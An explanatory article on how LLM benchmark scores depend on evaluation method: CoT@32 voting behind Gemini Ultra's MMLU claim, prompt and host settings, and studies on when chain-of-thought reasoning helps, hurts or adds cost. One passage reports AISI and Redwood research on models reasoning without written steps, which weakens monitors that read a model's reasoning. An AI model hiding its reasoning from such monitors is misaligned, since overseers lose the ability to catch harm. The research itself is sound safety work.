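In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which it said had scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU, an exam-style test that almost every developer reported at the time. Google compared this with 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, but GPT-4 had answered each question directly, while Gemini Ultra had written 32 chains of thought per question, which a program used to choose an answer. When both models answered directly, GPT-4 scored higher.

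### MMLU and the method with five examples

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent right. About 14,000 of the questions make up the test, and five others per subject serve as examples.

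In the standard method, the prompt contains the subject name, the five examples with the correct letter but no working, and the new question followed by "Answer:". The program then selects whichever of A, B, C and D the model rates most probable as the next token. The model writes no steps or other text, so an output cap has nothing to cut off. Some evaluators have the model generate the letter instead, because many programming interfaces do not provide the probabilities.

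Google also wrote that Gemini Ultra was the first model to exceed human experts on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated expert accuracy at 89.8 per cent, using the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile for exams where such figures existed and making "an educated guess" for the others. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04 per cent. The difference is a quarter of a percentage point, or about one standard error on a test of this length.

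### How CoT@32 chooses an answer

The technical report, Google's *Gemini* (2023), calls the other method CoT@32, short for chain of thought with 32 samples. The 32 is the number of responses per question, not the number of examples in the prompt. The method has three steps:

1. The model writes 32 chains of thought for the same question, each ending in an answer. They differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
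2. The program counts the answers. If the share of chains that agree on the most common one is above a threshold, that answer counts.
3. If agreement is too low, the program ignores all 32 chains and uses the model's direct answer.

Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent. If 24 of the 32 chains choose B, the program records B. If only 12 choose B and the rest are split among the other options, it records the direct answer, even if that is D. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions outside the final test.

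The main results and an appendix to the report together give four comparisons:

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, five examples (main results) | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| Direct answer (appendix) | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 points |
| 32 chains, always using the majority answer | 85.0 | 87.3 | GPT-4 by 2.3 points |
| CoT@32 | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points |

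GPT-4 has two scores for direct answering because OpenAI published the 86.4 per cent, while the 84.2 per cent apparently comes from Google's own run. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, point out that OpenAI had used a private snapshot of GPT-4. They measured 82.4 per cent with the public snapshot from June 2023. Chance explains little of this spread, since the standard error on the full test is below half a percentage point, according to *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026).

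Google published GPT-4's CoT@32 score, which it had measured through OpenAI's API. In the text of the report and in its launch announcement, however, it compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04 per cent with the previous record of 86.4 per cent. Mai and Liang objected that this was not a controlled comparison. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Gemini Ultra was almost four points better, when about one point of that gap came from using the more elaborate method with only one of the models.

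### Written steps, voting and the fallback rule

CoT@32 and plain majority voting differ only on questions where the chains disagreed, since only there does CoT@32 use the direct answer. On those questions, Gemini Ultra's direct answers were right more often than the vote, by enough to add 5.0 points to its score on the whole test. CoT@32 differs from direct answering only where the chains agreed, and there the vote added 6.0 points. Always using the majority answer therefore gained Gemini Ultra very little:

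6.0 points gained where chains agreed − 5.0 points lost where they disagreed = 1.0 point

For GPT-4, plain voting added 3.1 points, and the fallback rule added nothing more. By contrast, most of Gemini Ultra's rise from 84.0 to 90.0 per cent came from the fallback rule, which discards the model's written reasoning in some cases.

Google gave no score for a single chain of thought, so its figures do not separate the effect of written steps from the effect of voting. On MMMU, a test with questions about images, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4 per cent with one attempt per question and 62.4 per cent with a vote over 32. If voting helped as much on MMLU, a single chain would have scored about 82 per cent, two points below direct answering. This estimate is rough because it relies on a different test, but the MMLU score of 90.0 per cent is still poor evidence that a step-by-step prompt would have helped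 an ordinary user, who gets one response.

CoT@32 also produces much more output than a direct answer, which is a single letter. If each chain were 200 tokens long, it would use 6,400 output tokens per question.

### Each model's best method or the same method for all

One argument for Google's choice is that a fixed prompt may suit a model badly. *TurkishMMLU* (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Turkish questions modelled on MMLU, using five solved examples that showed no working. The model wrote out solutions to the examples as well as to the new question, and exceeded the output cap. Its score rose by 45.1 points with chain-of-thought examples, but the paper calls this gain misleading because many of the runs without working had failed before they reached an answer.

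*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence for adapting prompts. The researchers ran six models on seven tests with five kinds of prompt. When they used each model's best prompt instead of one plain prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1 to 76.3 per cent with the plain prompt, but Claude led by 80.6 to 78.4 when each had its best one. These differences are within the margins of error, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance. Choosing the best of five prompts by their scores on the test also slightly inflates every model's score.

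Comparing models by their best prompting methods is less fair when testers search harder for one model's method than for another's. Days after Google's announcement, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, replied with a method called Medprompt+. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* explains that the method combines the results of many elaborate and simple prompts, using GPT-4's confidence in each candidate answer. Microsoft first got 89.1 per cent on MMLU with an existing method that queried GPT-4 five times per question. Twenty queries per question raised the score to 89.56, and Medprompt+ raised it to 90.10, 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra. On a test of about 14,000 questions, that lead is roughly eight questions.

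Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* objected that Microsoft could not make a fair comparison because it had no access to Gemini Ultra and so could not run Medprompt+ on it. The newsletter made the same complaint about Google, but this was less justified, because Google had been able to run CoT@32 on GPT-4. However, Google had developed CoT@32 for its own model, and nobody had put the same effort into finding a method for GPT-4 until Microsoft did. Using each model's best published method, the two companies were tied.

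To compare models by the same method, Mai and Liang tested 25 of them on all 57 subjects with the same five examples, and published every prompt and response. Many of their scores were close to the developers' own, but some were up to five points lower. They could not make the prompts identical, because Anthropic's interface rejected prompts for Claude 2 that lacked its required layout, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until they added "Answer with only a single letter."

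Matched methods are the better starting point for choosing between two models, because the difference in scores then cannot come from one model having had 32 attempts. The best score matters more when the question is whether any available method lets a model do a dangerous task. Either way, the number of attempts should be reported with the score. Aali and colleagues' results also suggest a compromise, which is to give every model the same step-by-step prompt. Averaged over all models and tests, asking for written steps raised the score from 61.4 to 66.2 per cent, and then searching for better wording and examples raised it only to 66.3.

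### Later launches with unequal settings

Companies still announce their results in much the same way. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. They argue that company announcements rather than peer-reviewed papers now largely define which models are best.

Voting caused another dispute in February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3 with a score of 93.3 per cent on an American school mathematics competition. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, that score used the most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. With one attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3 per cent. An OpenAI employee questioned the comparison with o3-mini, which scored 86.6 per cent at high reasoning effort, between Grok 3's two scores.

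In more recent tables, the models are often set to do different amounts of reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6 at "Max", GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" and an earlier Gemini model at "High". Readers can see from these labels which settings Google used, as they could from "CoT@32" and "5-shot" in its 2023 table, but they cannot tell whether the models used similar numbers of tokens, because each company defines its own settings.

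### Four prompts for GPQA Diamond

Even without voting, evaluators run the same questions in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the prompts that four software libraries use for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The libraries also differ in their default temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

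| Library | Asks for step-by-step thinking | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Yes | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | No | 0.5 |

Two of these prompts come from OpenAI, and only one of them includes an instruction to reason in steps. Groq's prompt is identical to OpenAI's simple-evals prompt, except that it lacks the sentence "Think step by step before answering."

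Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a difference of about twelve of the 198 questions. Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with one unchanged set-up varied by similar amounts.

With 198 questions, the test was too small to rule out an effect of a few points. At a score of 77 per cent, the standard error for a single run is about three points, roughly eight times what it would be on MMLU. The test would have shown a large effect like those of 2022, but such an effect was unlikely in a model that reasons without being asked. Aali and colleagues also found no gain for o3 Mini, the only model in their study that they classed as a reasoning model. Its average score was 73.2 per cent without a request for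 steps and 72.7 per cent with one.

Developers' own GPQA Diamond scores are also easier to reproduce than the MMLU scores were. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on eight leading models from different companies, and none of its scores differed significantly from the published ones. The largest gap was 2.8 points. It found no evidence that companies had used majority voting to raise their scores. The gap had been wider for an older chat model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65 per cent, but Epoch AI measured 55 per cent over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed this to different settings, but could not identify which ones because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

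GPQA is of little use now for ranking the strongest models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated", meaning that top models have almost no room left to improve on it. But a test with well-known scores can still show whether a company is running a model properly.

### Companies that host open models

Anyone with suitable computers can run a model with public weights, so many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI sent the GPQA Diamond questions to several open models through different hosts and kept everything else the same. Scores differed between hosts for every model it tested. It found several causes that had nothing to do with what the model knew:

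- **Limits below the advertised ones.** SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut responses off early, even though Epoch AI had requested a higher output cap.
- **Limits too low for the test.** The larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond. Some hosts did not allow that many, so Epoch AI left them out.
- **Incomplete responses for other reasons.** Some hosts returned empty or broken-off text before the model had reached any cap. A few responses ran past a ten-minute time limit.
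- **A lost reasoning setting.** Epoch AI reached Amazon's hosting service through OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many hosts. The reasoning effort setting never arrived, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high.

The last fault could easily lead an evaluator to conclude that extra reasoning does not help gpt-oss. Comparing token counts across the three settings would reveal the problem, because the counts should differ if the model received each setting. The faults with limits are harder to avoid, since the host may not apply a high cap set in the request. An evaluator has to check whether the responses finished.

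Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally removes such errors before publishing a score, so these results probably exaggerate the differences a careful evaluator would report. Someone who runs a test once and doesn't check the total for errors could realistically see differences this large.

For simple question sets, the prompt's wording now matters less than whether the response can finish. Changing the prompt made no significant difference to gpt-oss, but a low output limit made some hosts unusable for the same test. This does not extend to agents, which use tools to work through a task over many steps. An agent's prompt is part of a larger program that also supplies the tools. Epoch AI reports that changing this program alone moved GPT-5's score on a set of software repair tasks by up to 11 per cent, and the score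 of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model, by up to 15 per cent.

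## A 2024 survey of which tasks gain from written reasoning

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that step-by-step prompts produced large gains on mathematics and formal logic and small ones elsewhere. They collected other researchers' results and ran their own experiments to test whether written steps help with almost any problem that calls for reasoning. Many researchers had expected this, although the largest gains in 2022 were on arithmetic.

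### Results from 110 papers

The team began with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. It kept the 110 that compared a step-by-step prompt with direct answering on the same model and test. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. The team left out systems with external tools, methods that query a model several times, such as majority voting, and models fine-tuned to write a chain of thought. If a paper tried several prompts, the team used the best step-by-step prompt and the best direct-answer prompt.

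Three of the 14 types of task gained most:

- **Symbolic tasks** gained 14.2 points on average. A computer program could solve these by following rules, such as putting words in alphabetical order.
- **Mathematics** gained 12.3 points.
- **Logical reasoning** gained 6.9 points.

Across these three types, the average score was 45.5 per cent with direct answers and 56.9 per cent with steps. Across all the others, it was 56.1 per cent with direct answers and 56.8 per cent with steps. Sprague and colleagues did not count that small rise as a success, because writing steps also takes more computation. A fairer test would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

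Some tests outside the three types also showed large gains, but many of them involved calculation or logic. One spatial reasoning test mainly requires the model to count steps in each direction. The "moral scenarios" questions in MMLU require the model to make two separate judgements and combine them. A few gains, including one on rating the quality of dialogues, had no such explanation.

Published results may overstate the benefit, since researchers tend to test a method where they expect it to work. This is less of a concern for the team's own experiments.

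### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

Sprague and colleagues tested 14 chat models, none of them reasoning models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Meta's Llama. In the main experiment, the prompt contained no worked examples and asked the model either to think step by step or to answer immediately. The team checked that direct responses gave the answer early, and adapted the program that extracts answers to suit each model and dataset. Without such checks, a low score for direct answers can mean only that the program found no answer, as probably happened to Kojima and colleagues on StrategyQA.

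| Type of task | Example | Direct (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Everyday physical and social situations | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | Murder mysteries, reading comprehension | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, school science | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Symbolic | Formal logic puzzles | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Mathematical | GSM8K, competition problems | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |

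The largest gain for a single model was 66.9 points, on GSM8K. Outside mathematics and symbolic tasks, 59 of the 182 pairs of a model and a dataset showed a statistically significant gain, and 26 of those 59 were on MMLU or MMLU-Pro.

The averages combine models that responded differently to written reasoning. In one task, a model reads a story and decides who should do which job. Written steps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on this task from 63.2 to 80.4 per cent, but lowered the score of Microsoft's Phi-3 Small from 61.6 to 47.2 per cent. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. The type of task is therefore only a rough guide to whether written steps will help a particular model.

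The wording of the instruction mattered less than it had in 2022. The team tried four well-known phrases on the smallest Llama 3.1 model and found only slight differences. Adding worked examples also did little to change which datasets gained from step-by-step reasoning.

### The equals sign in MMLU

To find out why written reasoning raised MMLU scores, Sprague and colleagues divided the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95 per cent of the total gain. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as those with written reasoning.

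The equals sign is a crude marker for mathematics, because a model can work out a sum in words or use the sign for something else. The sign also often appears only in the response, so the finding is better for explaining where the gain came from than for predicting which new questions will gain. The finding may still help explain why plain voting over 32 chains added so little to Gemini Ultra's MMLU score, since most of the exam's subjects involve no calculation.

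### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of solving a problem benefits from written steps. They distinguished planning, which turns a question into a formal description, from execution, which works out the answer from that description. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly correctly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20 per cent. The plan could be one line of Python, `people = 48 / 1.2`, and executing it gives 40.

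The researchers compared five methods on two sets of arithmetic problems and two sets of logic problems:

- The model answers directly.
- The model writes an ordinary chain of thought.
- The model writes a formal plan and then answers immediately.
- The model writes a formal plan and then works through it in steps.
- The model writes a formal plan and a separate program, called a symbolic solver, executes it.

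The plans were Python programs for the arithmetic problems and formal logic statements for the logic problems. The solver was the standard Python interpreter or Z3, an automatic theorem prover.

For many models and datasets, writing a plan and then answering immediately gave only a small part of the gain. Models did much better when they also wrote out the calculation, especially on arithmetic. The symbolic solver did better still in most comparisons, even though an arithmetic plan it could not parse counted as a wrong answer. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver.

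Wei and colleagues found that a calculator raised PaLM's GSM8K score by less than two points, but their calculator only redid the arithmetic in steps PaLM had already written. A solver does the whole calculation and tracks every intermediate value, so the two findings need not conflict.

Planning and execution also partly overlap. A Python program of several lines is itself a series of written steps, so a model that writes one has already done part of the work of a chain of thought. The experiment shows that a plan alone is usually not enough, but it leaves open whether writing out the plan helps.

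### Two tasks on which written steps lower accuracy

Psychologists have found that people do worse at some tasks when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted six such tasks in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* to test whether the same is true of models. Writing out steps clearly hurt the models' performance on three of them, including the two described here.

In one task, the model had to learn an artificial grammar, a set of hidden rules for forming strings of letters. A simple grammar might allow a T, then any number of Ps, then an X, so TPPX would be valid but TSPX would not. The researchers generated 100 more complicated grammars. For each one, they showed the model 15 valid strings and asked it to judge 44 new ones. Half of the new strings were valid, so guessing would get 50 per cent right. They made each invalid string by changing one letter of a valid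 one.

In the other task, the model assigned one of two labels to each of ten vehicles and was told after each guess whether it was right. It repeated the list until it got every label right in a single pass or had made 15 passes. One feature matched the label 80 per cent of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, so remembering the label for each plate would give a perfect score. The researchers used 240 lists.

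| Model | Grammar, direct (% right) | Grammar, with steps (% right) | Vehicles, direct (passes needed) | Vehicles, with steps (passes needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 2.3 | 6.4 |

Five other models lost between about two and nine points on the grammar task. The vehicle task shows more clearly what went wrong. With written steps, GPT-4o stayed at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80 per cent rule and ignoring the exceptions. When the prompt firmly told it to match licence plates, it did as well with steps as without. Writing steps had apparently led it to look for a general rule when it only needed to remember ten cases.

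Liu and colleagues also report a fall of 36.3 points on the grammar task for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They could not turn off its reasoning, so they compared its score of 57.7 per cent with the 94.0 per cent that a different model, GPT-4o, scored when it answered directly. They used 440 of the 4,400 problems for this comparison. These may have been easier than the full set, on which GPT-4o scored 87.5 per cent when it answered directly. The fall of 23.1 points in GPT-4o's own score when it wrote out steps is better evidence that the steps did harm.

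Of the remaining tasks, models also did worse at matching photographs of faces when they wrote out steps, and results on the other three were mixed. On one set of questions about whether two statements contradict each other, written steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent. At the hardest level of a task about choosing the best of four flats, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42 to 6 per cent, partly because it often gave no answer after its reasoning. Liu and colleagues chose only tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse, so their results show that written steps can greatly lower accuracy, but not how often they do.

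### What recent models solve without written steps

The direct scores in these studies are out of date, because newer models can solve much harder problems without writing anything first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this ability because developers often use one AI system to read another's reasoning and stop it before it does harm, which only works if the reasoning is written down. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make this oversight possible were weakening. Some were weakening faster than its researchers had expected, according to the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

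AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The models AISI had tested earlier solved only problems estimated to take such a student up to about six minutes.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers a wider range of tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The researchers used prompts and fixed output formats to prevent any reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.5 was right about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The task length at which frontier models reach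 that success rate had doubled about every year since 2019. AISI's 40 minutes and Redwood's three come from different tasks and different models, so the gap between them does not show how much GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.5.

Better pretraining seems to be one cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links the ability to reason without writing to lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning that the model predicts text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture also help it reason without writing. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draganover (2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers more than once. If so, it can do more sequential calculations before producing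 each token, which earlier models could do only by writing intermediate results.

### When the gain from written steps shrinks

Suppose an older model scores 20 per cent on a test when it answers directly and 60 per cent with written steps, while a newer one scores 85 and 95. The gain has fallen from 40 points to 10, but reasoning still matters, and the newer model can do more of it before it starts its answer. This test also leaves the newer model little room to improve, so a harder one might show a large gain from written steps again.

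The gain from written reasoning can also shrink for other reasons. On Chen and colleagues' "happy" number questions, it almost disappeared between two versions of GPT-4 because the later version responded differently to the chain-of-thought instruction. If the test questions were in a model's training data, it may reproduce memorized answers, which raises its direct score. Output caps can lower the score with written steps by truncating responses. An evaluator therefore needs to report both scores, not just the difference, and check the responses before deciding why the gain changed.

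### From prompted models to reasoning models

Sprague and colleagues recommended using chain of thought selectively, to save computation on tasks where it added little. This was good advice for the models they tested, since a user could ask for steps on an arithmetic problem and a direct answer to a general-knowledge question, and would usually lose little accuracy.

The advice does not carry over directly to reasoning models, because leaving out "think step by step" does not stop them from reasoning. Telling them to answer directly may not stop them either. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes cases in which models kept reasoning after that instruction.

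Trained reasoning may still help outside mathematics, where the survey found only small gains from prompting. Sprague and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a chain of thought, whereas a reasoning model has learned how to use one. They suggested that models trained more heavily to reason in steps might gain on a wider range of tasks. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant. It hurt performance on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model sometimes changed a correct first answer after further thinking. Such gains and losses can cancel out in an average over all commonsense questions.

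The finding that more steps can lower accuracy holds up better, although researchers now usually study it by varying the length of the reasoning. According to the same survey, accuracy often rises with length up to a point and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which the best length became shorter as models improved. Long reasoning may be linked to wrong answers partly because models write more on hard questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Experiments that limit the length avoid this problem. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend, and found that limiting the length reduced the harm from long deliberation.

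Many current models can also write a program, run it and continue reasoning from the result, so a user no longer has to choose between written steps and a symbolic solver. The model must still find a plan before a solver can execute it. On the school arithmetic that Sprague and colleagues used, the plan is often a few lines of Python, but on a hard competition problem most of the reasoning may go into finding it. Their results support giving a model tools for calculation, but they do not show that tools could replace its reasoning on harder problems.

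## A 2025 test of eight models, and the cost of longer answers

Sprague and colleagues compared step-by-step prompts with direct answering, but most people who type a question into a chat model ask for neither. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton business school, also tested questions with no such instruction. It found that "Think step by step" still raised the average scores of most ordinary chat models compared with a demand for an immediate answer. The instruction changed little for models that already wrote out steps unasked, and it made several models less consistent.

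### Three prompts and 25 runs per question

The team used GPQA Diamond, the same 198 science questions on which Epoch AI compared prompts. It tested five chat models with no trained reasoning stage and three reasoning models, all from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The three prompts were:

- "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- "Think step by step."
- No instruction at all. This version also left out a sentence that told the model how to word its final answer.

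Each model answered every question 25 times per prompt, giving 4,950 responses per model and prompt. The team also tried other wordings of the step-by-step instruction and found negligible differences, much as Sprague and colleagues had.

The table shows how scores changed when the prompt asked for steps instead of a direct answer.

| Model | Reasoning model | Average score (points) | Questions right in all 25 runs (points) |
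|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | No | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4, not significant | Significant fall |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 | −13.1 |

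### What a model does without an instruction

The gains in the table come partly from "Think step by step" and partly from "Answer directly", which stops a model from writing steps it would otherwise have written. When given neither instruction, many of the chat models still wrote a short chain of thought. Meincke and colleagues found that asking these models for steps had little effect.

Suppose a model scores 40 per cent when told to answer immediately, 50 per cent with no instruction and 51 per cent with "Think step by step". A researcher who uses the first score as the baseline will report a gain of 11 points from chain-of-thought prompting, but adding the phrase to an ordinary question raises the score by only one point.

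This distinction mattered less in 2022, because models rarely wrote steps unprompted. By 2025 many did, presumably because developers had trained them on answers that show their working. With such a model, leaving the phrase out makes little difference, but adding "just give me the answer" may lower the score by ten points or more. Evaluators sometimes add such an instruction to make marking easier, as Mai and Liang did when they told Claude 3 to reply with a single letter.

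The default prompt also dropped the sentence about wording, so a small difference between "no instruction" and "Think step by step" could come from either change.

### Higher averages with fewer questions always right

Asking each question once cannot show whether a model answers consistently. With 25 runs per question, the team could also count the questions that a model got right in every run, in at least 90 per cent of runs (23), or in more than half (13). These counts can move in a different direction from the average.

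An invented test of ten questions shows how. Four are easy for the model and six are hard.

| | Direct answers | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Four easy questions | All right in 25 of 25 runs | Two right in 25 runs, two in 24 |
| Six hard questions | Each right in 5 runs | Each right in 15 runs |
| Average score | 52% | 75.2% |
| Right in all 25 runs | 4 of 10 questions | 2 of 10 |
| Right in at least 23 runs | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
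| Right in at least 13 runs | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When the model writes out its steps, it gives 60 more correct responses on the hard questions and two fewer on the easy ones, so the average rises by 23 points. But those two extra errors halve the number of questions that the model always gets right.

Requiring 25 correct runs is very strict. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly and its runs are independent, it gets all 25 right with probability p²⁵. This is 78 per cent at p = 0.99 and 47 per cent at p = 0.97. A small rise in the error rate can produce a large fall on this measure, and the size of the fall depends on how many runs the researchers chose.

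Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 17.2 points, equivalent to 34 of the 198 questions. Meincke and colleagues think written steps sometimes cause errors on easy questions that the model would otherwise get right. A model that writes hundreds of tokens has many more chances to make a mistake than one that writes a single letter.

Lucky guesses could also explain part of the fall. If a model picks the same option every time on each four-option question it cannot solve, it will be right in all 25 runs on about a quarter of those questions, as long as the options stay in the same order. Written steps may make its guesses vary, and these questions would then no longer count as correct in all 25 runs. The published averages and counts do not separate this effect from real errors on easy questions.

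Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on both measures, so written steps do not always make a model less consistent. The average matters most to someone who asks each question once. The stricter counts matter more when a program sends a model thousands of similar requests and nobody checks the answers.

### Added time

Non-reasoning models took 35 to 600 per cent longer to answer requests for steps than direct requests, which added about 5 to 15 seconds. Reasoning models took 20 to 80 per cent longer, but this added 10 to 20 seconds because their responses were slower to begin with.

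Two of the three reasoning models improved by about three points, and the third got worse. They probably reasoned even under the direct prompt, so the test compared two reasoned answers. Meincke and colleagues concluded that such gains rarely justify the extra time. For the chat models, a gain of more than ten points may well be worth a 15-second wait, unless the model would have written the steps without the prompt.

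### Reasoning training on simple arithmetic

The added time comes mostly from added tokens, and reasoning training adds far more tokens than a prompt does. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* on 14 simple tasks, such as dividing two numbers, sorting a list and finding a median. A program generated new numbers for the test, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

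The study included Microsoft's chat model Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained further on long chains of thought, as well as a smaller pair. The researchers retested the reasoning versions with an output cap of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Output cap | Right (%) | Mean tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | High | 78.9 | 379 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | High | 72.2 | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1,024 | 53.5 | 1,014 |
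| Phi-4-mini | High | 54.6 | 292 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | High | 70.2 | 3,172 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 1,024 | 40.5 | 910 |

Phi-4-reasoning used 16 times as many tokens as Phi-4 and scored almost seven points lower. Asked to divide 846 by 18, Phi-4 gave the right answer, 47, in 47 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 tokens. It reached the same answer by long division, then checked it by multiplying back, by splitting both numbers into prime factors and by rounding them to 900 and 20. The researchers sorted long responses by hand and judged that 41 per cent of Phi-4-reasoning's consisted mainly of repeated checking, while 16 per cent were long mainly because of useful intermediate steps.

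The training can also help, as in the smaller pair, where Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored almost 16 points higher than Phi-4-mini with answers about eleven times as long. Srivastava and colleagues attribute wasted tokens in general to training on long chains of thought, but the effect of this training on accuracy evidently depends on what the model could do before.

Under the 1,024-token cap, Phi-4-reasoning lost another 19 points. Its responses averaged about ten tokens below the cap, so most must have reached it or come very close. Some of its remaining correct answers may come from unfinished responses, because the marking program searched the last lines of a response when it found no answer in the required format. The cap also reversed the result for the smaller pair. Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell to 40.5 per cent, well below Phi-4-mini, whose average response was no more than a third of the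 cap.

These tasks are far easier than the problems developers build reasoning models to solve, so the study provides little evidence on whether long reasoning is worthwhile for hard problems.

### Price per token and price per answer

For a user who pays by the token, the cost of a response is

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

Output tokens include any hidden reasoning. *DuoCook* (2026), a study of models planning in a cooking game, lists GPT-6 Astra's October 2026 prices as 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens. At that output price, a response of Phi-4's average length would cost about 2 cents, and one of Phi-4-reasoning's average length about 30 cents.

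Companies publish prices per token, but buyers need to know the price per answer. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well listed prices predict actual costs. They ran eight models on nine sets of questions, almost 12,000 questions in all, calculated each model's cost, and compared every pair of models on every set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8 per cent), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run.

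One question from a school mathematics competition asks for the chance that a lottery prize winner won the grand prize. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved it by the same method and wrote visible answers of similar length.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Reasoning tokens | Visible tokens | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $14 | 461 | 562 | 1.4 cents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3 | 11,749 | 586 | 3.7 cents |

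Over all nine sets, Gemini 3 Flash cost 643 dollars and GPT-5.2 cost 527, although Gemini's listed price was 78 per cent lower. Leaving reasoning tokens out of the calculation reduced the average number of reversals per set from 6.1 to 1.8. Differences in the amount of reasoning therefore explain most of the mismatch between listed prices and actual costs.

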